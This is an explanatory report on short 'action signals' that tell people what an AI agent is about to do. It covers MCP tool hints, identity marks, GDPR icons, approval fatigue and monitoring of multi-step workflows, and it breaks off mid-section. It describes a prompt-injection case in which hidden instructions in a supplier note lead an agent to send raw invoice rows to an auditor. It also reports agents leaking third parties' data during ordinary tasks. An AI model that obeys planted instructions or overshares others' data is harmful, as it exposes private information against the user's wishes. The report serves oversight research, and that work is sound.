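# Short Symbols and Labels That Tell People What an AI Agent Is About to Do

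## What is an action signal, and what would it have to achieve?

An action signal is a short symbol, label or code that an AI agent shows before it acts, so that people can see what it will do, with what data and for whom. Agents now send messages, spend money and share files for their users, often in quick succession. Action signals are one proposed way to keep users and other affected people informed. The idea borrows from hazard symbols on chemical drums and padlock icons in web browsers, which also convey one important fact at a glance.

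An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other software or in the world. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. The agent acts by calling tools, which are outside functions such as "send email" or "delete file". Without tools, a model can read an expense receipt but cannot file it.

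The user is the person who gave the agent its task. An approval prompt is a message that pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses the next action. Users of Anthropic's products can set these permissions for each action, so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. An affected person is anyone other than the user for whom the action has consequences. A standalone chatbot may affect only its user. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email, it also affects at least the recipient, who may not know that an AI system is involved.

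### Ana, Ben and the spreadsheet

Suppose Ana's AI agent, which has access to her email and files, is about to email her landlord a spreadsheet of household bills, as Ana asked. The spreadsheet shows what the flat costs to heat, which the landlord wants to know. It also has a second sheet, which Ana has not opened for months, containing her flatmate Ben's bank details.

A short signal might read:

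> SEND EMAIL · 1 spreadsheet · for Ana

The label is accurate and includes all three contents: the action, the data, and the person the agent is acting for. But Ana would learn almost nothing new from it. A fuller version, "EMAIL TO LANDLORD · spreadsheet with bank details · for Ana", names the recipient and the sensitive part. That gives her a reason to open the file, though she might assume the bank details are her own.

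Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps to locate the gap. It holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting it came from. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parts the theory uses to describe any flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the data is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information may pass. Ben gave Ana his account number so that she could pay him back, and the email breaks those terms. An action signal has a natural place for the sender and the type of information, and it can include the recipient as part of the action, but it has no set place for Ben or his terms.

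This can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. In a pilot with OpenClaw, an agent that works across a user's applications, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, 67 of them on steps where the agent had successfully done what the user asked. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents everyday requests with no adversary present. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, and the agent includes personal shopping items. Twelve of the 15 agents leaked something in more than half of the 117 test scenarios, and rates across all 15 ranged from 13.7% to 98.3%. The researchers had searched for scenarios that lead agents to overshare, so the figures are useful for comparing agents but not for estimating how often the mistake happens in ordinary use.

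Ana needs to know whose bank details the file holds, whether the landlord has any use for them, and that she may be unable to recall the email. She also needs a way to send a copy without the second sheet. Ben needs to know that his details are about to reach someone he did not choose, who requested this, and how to object before they arrive. He is worse off than Ana because the signal appears on her screen. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this "asymmetric consent", where one person turns on an agent that can then access other people's messages and data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the person who grants permission is often not the one who needs a remedy.

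### How it differs from labels, badges and logs

Several existing devices resemble an action signal but would not have helped in Ana's case. One is a label on finished content, which marks a text or picture as machine-made. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires such a mark, in machine-readable form, on synthetic content. If the assistant's email had carried one, the landlord's software could have detected that a machine wrote it, but Ben's bank details would still have arrived.

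A badge that reads "this is an AI" identifies the system but doesn't tell people what it is about to do. Article 50(1) of the same law requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but often they already do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a policy with a chatbot after seeing an "AI" label, a disclosure of the chatbot's intent, or nothing. Of those who saw nothing, 98% still correctly identified what they had talked with. Disclosing the intent to persuade did make the chatbot less persuasive. An action signal is more like that disclosure than like the badge, because it also tells people what the system is trying to do.

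A log records what the agent did, for someone to read later, and it can be long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw record ran to 7,230 words. An action signal leaves out nearly all of that detail so that it can reach the user before the agent sends the email.

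Access permissions don't tell people what an agent is about to do either. They settle what it may do, which for Ana's assistant includes sending any file to anyone in her address book. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, Sato (2026) argues that no existing standard gives agents a way to declare what they believe they are doing when they act. Sato proposes a signed declaration addressed to other software, but an action signal has to work on people, which is harder.

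### Notice, understand, believe, act

Researchers who study product labels and workplace signs use the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model to explain why warnings fail. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) describe how a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver, whose attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation then determine what the receiver does. Conzola and Wogalter (2001), in *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, stress that processing can stop at any stage.

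For an action signal to work, people must notice it, understand it, believe it, and act on it in time. If, hypothetically, nine in ten of the people who reach each step get past it, only about two thirds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66) complete all four. A good score on one step is therefore weak evidence that the signal works overall.

*Noticing* a signal means turning attention to it and then keeping it there long enough to take it in. Asking people afterwards whether they did either is a poor test. In the chatbot experiment, 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label later reported having seen one.

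*Understanding* covers both what the symbol means and what to do about it. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which adapts C-HIP to computer security, Cranor separates the two: a user may understand that a warning is serious but not know which steps would avoid the danger. Ana might understand "bank details" but not know how to remove a sheet from the file.

Whether people *believe* a signal depends on its record. Cranor notes that people take an indicator less seriously once it has raised false alarms. People can also be wrong to trust what they see, because an attacker may forge or hide the signal. Malicious websites have made browsers display a padlock when there was no secure connection.

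*Acting in time* is where agents differ most from the hazards C-HIP's designers had in mind. The label on a tin of solvent stays there as long as the tin does, but an agent can send an email in a second. Cranor also adds capability to the model, since a person may understand and want to act but have no means to. Ana has a "refuse" button, but Ben has none, even if someone shows him the signal.

Wogalter and colleagues list four components of an effective warning: a word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences, and instructions for avoiding them. An action signal such as "EMAIL TO LANDLORD · spreadsheet" has none of these. In Cranor's terms it is a notice, which describes something and leaves the judgement to the reader. Yet its designers would want it to work as a warning on the one occasion in fifty when something is wrong.

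### What counts as oversight

Oversight means that a person can understand what the agent is about to do, judge whether it should, and stop or change it. A pause button alone is not enough, because the person must also be able to tell when to press it. Passi and Singh name four conditions for oversight: adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control, and timely intervention. In their view, builders provide the last far more readily than the first two, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

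The C-HIP warning chain does not cover judgment. It can end in compliance because the author of a workplace warning knows the right response in advance, such as wearing a respirator. The right response to an action signal isn't known in advance. Allowing the email is correct on most days but wrong on this one, and Ana can notice, understand and believe the signal, then promptly press "allow" without exercising any oversight. A high refusal rate would not prove that the signals work either.

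Timing also matters because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes, emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents act faster than people can follow or do things that nobody can reverse. A signal before the act is therefore more useful than an equally clear one after it. Signals are only one form of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that they also set limits before a run, planned with the agent, and reviewed the results.

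### The case for short signals, and the basic doubt

The practical case for short signals is that one task can require dozens of actions, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Few people will read a paragraph before each action, and a phone screen has little room for one. Symbols may also help people who cannot read the language of the text, which is one reason Wogalter and colleagues recommend them. The researchers also warn that pictures work best for simple, concrete ideas, so an envelope is easier to draw than "somebody else's bank details."

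Despite their scepticism, Passi and Singh want builders to compress raw information into timely cues that people can interpret and act on. In a biology laboratory where they did fieldwork, for example, a researcher checks an agent's analysis of how fruit flies walk by looking at two lines on a plot, one for each front leg. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check is quick, but it requires someone who knows how flies walk. It also misses the error if the agent shifts every label by a single video frame, because the plot still looks plausible.

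A short signal can come with more detail. In *How might AI agents make work visible?*, Downs sketches an interface for GOV.UK, the British government's website, in which each proposed task appears as a brief label that opens to show its requirements and consequences. A companion post, *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, adds a screen that lists the information the user is about to share, with a swipe to confirm. These are design ideas without test results, but Ana would have needed something roughly like that confirmation screen.

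The basic doubt is that a person can be fully informed and still unable to judge. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while also supervising the system that pursues it. Each approval requires some expertise in the task, a memory of the steps so far and a guess at side effects. Repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because relying on agents over longer periods erodes the skills that oversight needs.

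They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, quick approvals from tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim. This should worry designers of action signals, which are meant to be easy to skim.

Mitchell and colleagues consider better transparency tools necessary but insufficient, since explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's opinion, and require the same attention that heavy use exhausts. They also argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, so people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines.

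Experiments with chatbots give the doubt some support. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 2,610 people in which telling them only that the chatbot was an AI changed none of the measured perceptions of it. Warnings that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree, lowered trust slightly but had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. This result is in some tension with the finding that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion, and neither study gave people an action to stop.

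The weight this doubt deserves probably depends on the action. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues collect comes from programmers, essay writers and operators of older automated systems, whose work is hard to check. Ana can see without any special skill that her landlord has no use for Ben's account number, but she needs to learn that it is in the file while she is still paying attention to the prompts. If the assistant instead proposed changing a folder's sharing permissions, she might read every word correctly and still not know who would gain access.

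## What signals do agents already give, and who requires them?

A standard vocabulary for agent actions already exists, but its designers wrote it for software. It is part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic proposed in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. A company that wants agents to use its email service, for example, runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools. The application that runs the agent, called the client, reads the list and passes it to the model. Each entry can include tool hints, which are yes/no statements by the tool's maker about how the tool behaves.

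### Four yes/no hints

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines four hints and the default value a client should assume if a tool's maker omits one. The last column adds the values an honest maker would probably give for a tool that sends email.

| Hint | What "yes" means | If missing | "Send email" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool creates, changes and deletes nothing | No | No |
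| Destructive | The tool can do more than add: it may delete or overwrite | Yes | No |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No | No |
| Open-world | The tool can deal with an unpredictable set of outside parties, as a web search does | Yes | Yes |

An action is "idempotent" if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but sending an email isn't, because sending it twice puts two copies in the landlord's inbox.

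By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, destroy things, have a new effect each time it runs and reach outsiders. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that optional hints made it easy for makers to join, but many servers have none, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The vocabulary allows only ten descriptions of a tool. Read-only tools can differ only in whether they are open-world, because the destructive and idempotent hints matter only when a tool changes something. That gives two descriptions for read-only tools and eight (2 × 2 × 2) for all others.

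Ana's email to her landlord fits one of the ten, and all four answers are correct. They partly cover the action, the first thing an action signal should contain, because they separate sending from reading. They don't cover the data or the person the agent acts for. A birthday greeting to Ana's mother would have the same four answers, because the hints describe the tool, and the tool's maker fills them in before anyone writes an email.

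The "no" for destructive is also misleading in her case. An email only adds a message to an inbox, so it isn't destructive by MCP's definition. But Ana may be unable to recall it, and for Ben, having his bank details disclosed could be worse than losing a file, which might have a backup. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive actions would send the email without asking her.

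### Clients must distrust the hints but need not show a prompt

Technical standards use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations, which developers may set aside for good reason. In its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026) says that clients MUST treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The measures that users would see are all SHOULDs. Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, display an indicator when it calls one, and ask the user to confirm operations. Clients should also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, "to avoid malicious or accidental data exfiltration" (data leaving without permission).

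Seeing the inputs would help Ana more than all four hints. The inputs to an email tool normally include the recipient's address, the message and the attachment, so she would learn where the spreadsheet was going. But the attachment would probably appear only as a file name, so she still wouldn't see Ben's details on the second sheet.

The rule of distrust addresses a problem that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised during the original design review. He pointed out that the information would be useful if clients could trust it, but they can't. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers altogether. The designers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. A company can reasonably rely on hints from servers it runs itself, but someone who installs a stranger's server has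 little reason to.

Even accurate hints rarely reach people. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol reported that no MCP client displayed them in its approval prompts.

Since November 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let makers attach icons to their tools, according to its *Key Changes* (2025). Each maker supplies its own image, so one company's envelope and another's paper plane could mean the same thing. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers on the code-sharing site GitHub and found hints on 325 of the tools and icons on none.

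### A census of 98,291 tools

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) made a much larger count in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, a public directory that then listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out 9,454 that had no internet address, because examining those would have meant running the makers' code. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools, without calling any. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

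One publisher, registered as pipeworx-io, supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four hints on every one, so the overall figures overstate how widely other makers use hints. Only 26% of all the tools had no hints, but the share rises to 47.2% when that publisher is excluded. Of the remaining tools, only 30.3% had all four. The most common combination in the full census (read-only, not destructive, idempotent, open-world) was that publisher's template, which covered 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers.

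Makers declared a destructive operation for only 3.1% of the tools, and removing the large publisher hardly changes the figure. The other 97% aren't necessarily safe. Makers had filled in the destructive hint on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it has no meaning, and only 12.9% of tools had a destructive hint that applied to them. A maker could also truthfully label a tool "not destructive" even if it sends private data to the wrong person.

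A client that follows the rules should assume that a tool with no hints is destructive, so it would flag the 26% without hints along with the 3.1% that declare a danger. If each tool is counted once, about nine in ten of those warnings would reflect missing information rather than a declared risk. Users would have good reason to stop taking the warnings seriously.

The census covers only what makers declare, on servers that answered, and it counts an obscure tool as much as one that agents call all day. Trofimov and Novikov were mainly interested in the lack of any hint for whether an action can be reversed. In their example, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel, then cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund on the flight. The two booking tools could carry identical hints despite this difference.

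### Proposals for richer hints

MCP's contributors know that the vocabulary is limited. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April 2026, mentions six independent proposals to change it. One, by contributors from GitHub and OpenAI, would add hints about trust and sensitivity. Microsoft's Kapil Sharma (kapil8811) offers a trial implementation in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It would let servers declare the kind of data involved (health, personal, financial or login credentials), where the data comes from and where it goes, and how severe the outcome could be.

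"Financial data, outside destination" would have warned Ana better than any of the four current hints, though it would not show that the account was Ben's. It would also have to apply to this particular email, not to the email tool in general. Hints that change from one call to the next are listed in the charter as an open question. The trust and sensitivity proposal was still a draft at that point, and the group can only recommend changes to the specification.

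### Marks that show who or what is acting

Designers of signs for people have mostly started from a different worry, that someone may not realise they are dealing with a machine. This worry became practical in April 2026 for the Credentials Community Group, a digital identity forum at the web standards body W3C, after an agent called Morrow posted to its mailing list. Alkhraishi (2026), writing for the chairs, kept the list's existing rule against bots and invited members to discuss how people should use language models there. Steven Rowat, a list member, complained that nothing had shown at the outset that Morrow was not human, and proposed a compulsory prefix, so that the agent would sign as "X-Morrow".

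Ma (2026), in *LLMs and Agents usage in the CCG*, suggested an asterisk instead, then pasted in a fuller scheme and labelled it as a language model's work. In that scheme, `*Morrow` is a fully autonomous agent, a tilde means a human is assisting, and `^Morrow^Moses` is an agent acting with authority delegated by Moses. Square brackets give the scope, so `*Morrow[trade-exec]` may carry out trades. An emoji version uses a robot for autonomy, a key for delegated authority, a human silhouette for acting on behalf of a particular person, and scales for the power to make binding contracts.

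Unlike MCP's hints, this scheme names the person the agent acts for. If Ana's landlord received an email from `^Assistant^Ana[email-send]`, he could tell that a machine had sent it on her authority. But he would learn this only after the email arrived. The brackets show what the agent is allowed to do in general, not what it is about to do, and none of the marks describes the data.

The draft also uses the asterisk inconsistently. In the punctuation version it means "fully autonomous", but the emoji version keeps it in front of every name, including that of an agent a human operates. Ma was brainstorming, and ended by asking other members for the smallest set of emoji that might become universal. The scheme is one participant's idea and is not a W3C standard.

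In an earlier message in the thread, which Herman (2026) quotes, Ma suggested special pronouns, such as "ax" for an autonomous agent and "hx" for a human proxy, to show who is ultimately responsible. Herman preferred letters after the agent's name, like the MD after a doctor's, to show what the agent knows, what it may do, what it is doing now, who it acts for and how far others trust it. In a follow-up, Herman added codes such as EXEC and FIN, partly so that users could tell an agent that can act from one that only advises. Of the thread's ideas, these letters come closest to an action signal, because they include both the current activity and the person behind it. But they would have to change with each task, which letters after a name don't normally do, and they still leave out the data.

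IEEE 3152 has the formal standing that these proposals lack. IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional association, approved it in December 2024 as a standard for identifying whether a human, a machine or a combination is behind a communication. The published text, which IEEE (2025) runs to 42 pages, defines visual, textual and auditory marks. Watson (2025), in *IEEE 3152*, lists five cases:

- a human, unaltered
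- an autonomous AI system
- a hybrid that works under human oversight
- a human whose actions an AI steers
- media that AI has significantly altered

The marks appear at the start of an interaction and show who or what is in control, not the next action or its data. They are also hard to apply to Ana's email. If she reads the agent's text and checks the attachment, the email comes from a hybrid under human oversight. If she presses "allow" without looking, it is closer to the work of an autonomous system, but her application could not easily detect the difference. The landlord could then see a mark for human oversight on an email that nobody had checked.

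Watson writes that a growing number of organisations are experimenting with such marks, but doesn't name any. Dubai requires its government bodies and those working with them to use a set of icons, which is voluntary for everyone else. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves launch of pioneering human-machine collaboration classification system* announced the set in July 2025. It has five icons for the division of work between people and machines and nine for the stage of work. Dubai Future Foundation's *Icons for human-machine collaboration* lists the five levels as "all human", "human led", "machine assisted", "machine led" and "all machine". The stages include data collection, writing and translation.

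The icons are labels for finished research and publications. Authors put them on the cover, in a footnote or in a disclaimer, so nobody would see them in time to stop an action. For a designer of action signals, the way the icons combine is more useful than what they mean. Pairing one icon for the stage of the work with one for the level of machine involvement gives 45 possible statements from 14 pictures, and a signal could pair an action with a type of data in the same way. The foundation acknowledges that "machine assisted" is harder to define than the levels next to it, and it avoids percentages because nobody can measure a machine's contribution objectively. It also rejects the idea that an icon shifts responsibility away from the author.

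### What the law requires

European data protection law allows for something close to a standard advance sign. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations to tell people how they use their data. Article 12(7) lets them combine this information with standardised icons that give "a meaningful overview of the intended processing". Icons shown on a screen must be machine-readable. Article 12(8) lets the European Commission decide what the icons show and how organisations should provide them.

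In principle, this suits Ben better than anything so far. The word "intended" refers to the future, and the information is for the person the data is about, not the person using the software.

The Commission never issued the icons. During the negotiations over the law, the European Parliament proposed a set, some of which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) reproduces. Each icon stood for a promise, such as collecting no more data than necessary or passing none to commercial third parties, and a column showed whether the organisation kept it. The negotiators rejected the set and left the task to the Commission. Article 92, as reprinted by the consultancy DATUREX, gives the Commission this power from 24 May 2016 with no end date. In January 2025 the German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) still listed the icons among the measures it wanted from the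 Commission, and noted that it had already submitted its own proposal.

Part of the difficulty seems to have been agreeing on the icons. Linkomies reports in *GDPR data protection icons could enhance transparency* that several groups were developing rival sets, although the system needs one set for the whole EU, and that people interpret icons through their culture and the symbols they already know. Rossi and Palmirani note in *What's in an Icon* that earlier data protection icons had not spread widely either. Britain has since added a provision to its version of the law, in *Rights of the data subject*, that allows its data protection regulator to publish standardised icons but does not require it to.

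Parliament's icons would not have helped Ben in any case, because he needed to know about one email and they described an organisation's general practice, such as giving "no data to commercial third parties". *Counterfactual Explanations* takes this generality as a sign that legislators did not expect information about individual cases. The GDPR also exempts what private people do for purely personal or household purposes, which probably covers Ana, though not the company that supplies her agent.

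Current EU talks on privacy signals concern messages from people to services. EDRi's *Privacy Signals* (2026), a guide from a network of digital rights groups, describes a choice that a person makes once and that a browser, app or operating system then sends to websites automatically. The websites would have to respect it. Such a signal could tell a service what Ben wants, but it wouldn't tell him what the service was about to do.

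Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes binding disclosure duties. Besides its rules on AI interaction and machine-readable marks, it requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The code of practice and icons of June 2026 help companies meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary and the Act prescribes no specific icon, but the duties apply either way. They all concern AI interaction and AI content, not an agent's next action.

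The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require that people be able to oversee and stop them. The rules do not require a sign before each action, and a household assistant like Ana's is unlikely to count as high-risk.

None of these laws requires an agent to show its user, or anyone else, a signal before it acts. MCP's specification comes closest because it recommends showing inputs and asking for confirmation, but it has no legal force. The application Ana uses therefore determines what she sees before the email is sent, and Ben has no right under any of these rules to see a signal.

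## How much can a short signal say before it leaves out what matters?

An application that shows one short line before each action has to leave out nearly everything else about the action. Engineers call this lossy compression. A JPEG photograph takes up less space than the original because the software permanently discards detail that people rarely notice. Similarly, the designer of an action signal has to decide which facts a person can do without when allowing or refusing an action.

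### 576 messages from 21 symbols

Suppose a designer gives agents a fixed code with four parts. The categories here are invented, but they resemble those in real proposals.

| Part | Options | Number | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | read, create, change, delete, send, publish, pay, grant access | 8 | 3.0 |
| Data | health, money, location, logins and identity, private messages, other | 6 | 2.6 |
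| Acting for | the user, their household, their employer, someone else | 4 | 2.0 |
| Can it be undone? | fully, partly, not at all | 3 | 1.6 |

One choice from each row gives 8 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 576 possible messages. A bit is the information in one yes/no answer. Nine answers can distinguish 512 messages and ten can distinguish 1,024, so identifying one of 576 takes about 9.2 bits (log₂ 576). Few people would learn 576 separate pictures, but giving each option its own symbol reduces the number to 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 21. People might still not understand those 21 without being taught.

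Some combinations mean nothing. Reading a file, for example, leaves nothing to undo. One file can also hold several kinds of data, and if the code allows any mix of the six kinds, the total rises to 6,048 (8 × 63 × 4 × 3). The code still needs only 21 symbols, but a single line could be nine symbols long.

Ana's email to her landlord would come out as:

> SEND · MONEY · FOR USER · CANNOT UNDO

All four parts are correct. But Ana asked for the email, so she already knew the action and who it was for, which take up five of the 9.2 bits. She also knew that a spreadsheet of household bills is about money. Only the last part could be new to her, and most people already know that about email.

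The code leaves out the recipient, the exact file, and Ben. If Ana has 200 contacts and 50 files with financial data in them, the same four symbols fit 10,000 emails (200 × 50), including a sensible one to her accountant. Identifying the right one would take another 13.3 bits, more than the whole code carries. The designer could use one more bit to add a pair of symbols for "your own data" and "somebody else's data". This small addition would help because it would give Ana a reason to open the file, but it still wouldn't tell her that the data is Ben's.

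Length is not the main obstacle. "Ben's bank details to landlord" is five words, shorter than the coded line, and would probably have stopped her. Ordinary language can name Ben and the landlord, whereas a fixed code has only the categories its designer chose. But to produce those five words, the software would have to open the file, find the second sheet, recognise the account as Ben's, and pick out this fact from everything else about the email.

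### Which distinctions deserve a symbol?

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort agent actions by their effects. They listed the possible effects of actions on a phone screen, then revised the list in workshops with 12 experts from a large technology company. The first draft had a category for effects on the user but none for effects on other people, and the workshops led them to add one, "impact on other users". It includes exposing other people's data to third parties, which is exactly Ben's situation. The final taxonomy has 10 general categories and 35 specific ones, far too many to show on a phone screen.

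The categories for reversibility also became more complicated. The draft, like the invented code, had three degrees: instant undo, undo in several steps, and no undo without outside help. The experts found this too simple. Some messaging apps let people retract a message for only two minutes. A customer can easily cancel an order before it ships, but afterwards has to return the goods. Undoing something can also leave traces, such as a notification that someone has already read. The final version has five degrees of reversibility and a separate category for what remains after an undo.

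Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also settled on five classes, in their case for agents' tools. They count an action as exactly restorable only if three conditions hold:

- a full record of the earlier state exists
- whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it

Deliberately sending content to outsiders goes in the highest class, for actions that nobody can undo, even if the sender can delete the stored message. That class describes Ana's email much better than MCP's "destructive" hint, for which the accurate answer was "no".

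However, the classes are hard to apply consistently. Sufi, one of the coauthors, reviewed 148 ratings from their draft registry of 536 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and were lower in six. Some differences came from disagreement over whether to count outsiders who might see a change. One person's review can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that two careful people could put different "can it be undone?" symbols on the same action.

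The difference between drafting something and sending it probably deserves a symbol. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examined how much students trusted OpenClaw with different tasks. They seemed to want a confirmation step because an action was irreversible and visible to outsiders, more than because the stakes were high. They had seen the agent draft text in earlier tasks, and the interface did not make clear when the agent would act on the outside world without pausing. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

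A longer list of actions can separate drafts from external communication and still miss other distinctions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating further agents. It rates drafts as fully reversible and external communication as hard to reverse. But it puts notifying one customer and publishing to the world in the same external communication class.

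Some actions will fall outside any short list of categories. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) grouped actions into spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions in the study fit none of these categories, so the agent carried them out automatically in the version where participants set rules by category.

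Users may not realise such gaps exist. In 2012 and 2013 a US government agency brought app developers and consumer groups together to agree on short privacy notices for phone apps. They chose seven kinds of data and eight kinds of recipient. Balebako, Shay and Cranor (2014), in *Is Your Inseam a Biometric?*, asked 791 people to sort 52 examples into these categories. For 23 of the examples, no category received more than 60% of the answers. Four people who had taken part in the drafting also took the survey, and they disagreed with one another on some examples.

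Participants seldom chose "none of the above", which the researchers took as a sign that people thought the categories covered everything. If people think the same of action signals, a user who sees no warning symbol may conclude there is nothing to worry about.

One of the examples was a photo of a tax form. Most participants called it a "user file", but three of the four experts called it "financial information". Ana's spreadsheet also fits both categories, and a signal reading "SEND · FILE" would be accurate but even less useful to her. Balebako and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding the specific data after the category, so that a notice about health information would also mention steps, sleep and weight.

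All these vocabularies describe what an agent does much better than why it does it. Even the category that Zhang and colleagues call "user intent" consists of activities such as communication and configuration. Ana's purpose is to show her landlord what the flat costs to heat. If the signal showed that purpose next to a list of the file's contents, Ben's account number would look out of place.

But one purpose usually serves another. The agent sends the email to report the heating costs, perhaps to get the landlord to replace the boiler so that Ana will have a warmer flat. A symbol for the immediate purpose would add little to "send", and one for the final purpose could cover almost anything the agent does. A useful purpose to show is somewhere in between and changes from task to task, so a fixed set of symbols suits it poorly. Ana's original request, in her own words, would usually be a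 better guide.

### When every step looks permitted

Better symbols won't help if the problem lies in how several actions combine. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name looks ordinary. If the user presses "allow", the auditor gets the data the user wanted to withhold.

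Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because people can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the request itself, as when an agent asks to send a file to someone the user has ruled out.

A label based only on the final request can't reveal a cumulative violation. In the invoice task, the agent could build report.csv from the totals or from the raw rows. Either way, it ends with the same request to send report.csv to the auditor, so the label must be the same. Warning the user in both cases would raise a false alarm in one, and warning in neither would miss the violation in the other, even if the label could use more symbols.

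In the invoice case, software that opened the file could add "contains invoice rows" to the label, and a user who remembered the original restriction might notice the problem. But looking inside doesn't always help. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the limit for a single purchase, but together they come to $270. Someone who examined only the third purchase, however closely, couldn't tell that two others came before it.

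An approval can also go out of date. In another of their examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The software checks the total when it is $210,000 and correctly lets the case through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but nothing repeats the check. A "below the limit" signal would have been true when it appeared but false by the time the insurer offered a quote.

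Like the previous two examples, the one in *SafetyDrift* (2026) doesn't involve an attacker. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback for the team. The agent searches the customer records, which is a reasonable first step, then sends an email that includes the raw data.

A signal can draw on earlier steps if the software keeps a record of them. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which sources. In scripted tests, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. Without the comparison with the user's instructions, it detected 30, and false alarms on harmless requests rose from 5 to 15 out of 120.

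Waghmare and Sufi tried a simpler rule. Once an agent has read any data, their software treats every action that could send data out as impossible to undo, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of earlier agent runs, they could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a rule that requires approval for everything except reading. The 11 extra cases all depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. But the rule doesn't account for what the agent has read, so it would give the auditor's email the same class whether the file held totals or raw rows.

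### What people caught when they had more to read

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions with more information. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided whether to allow 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, and took up to 12 steps.

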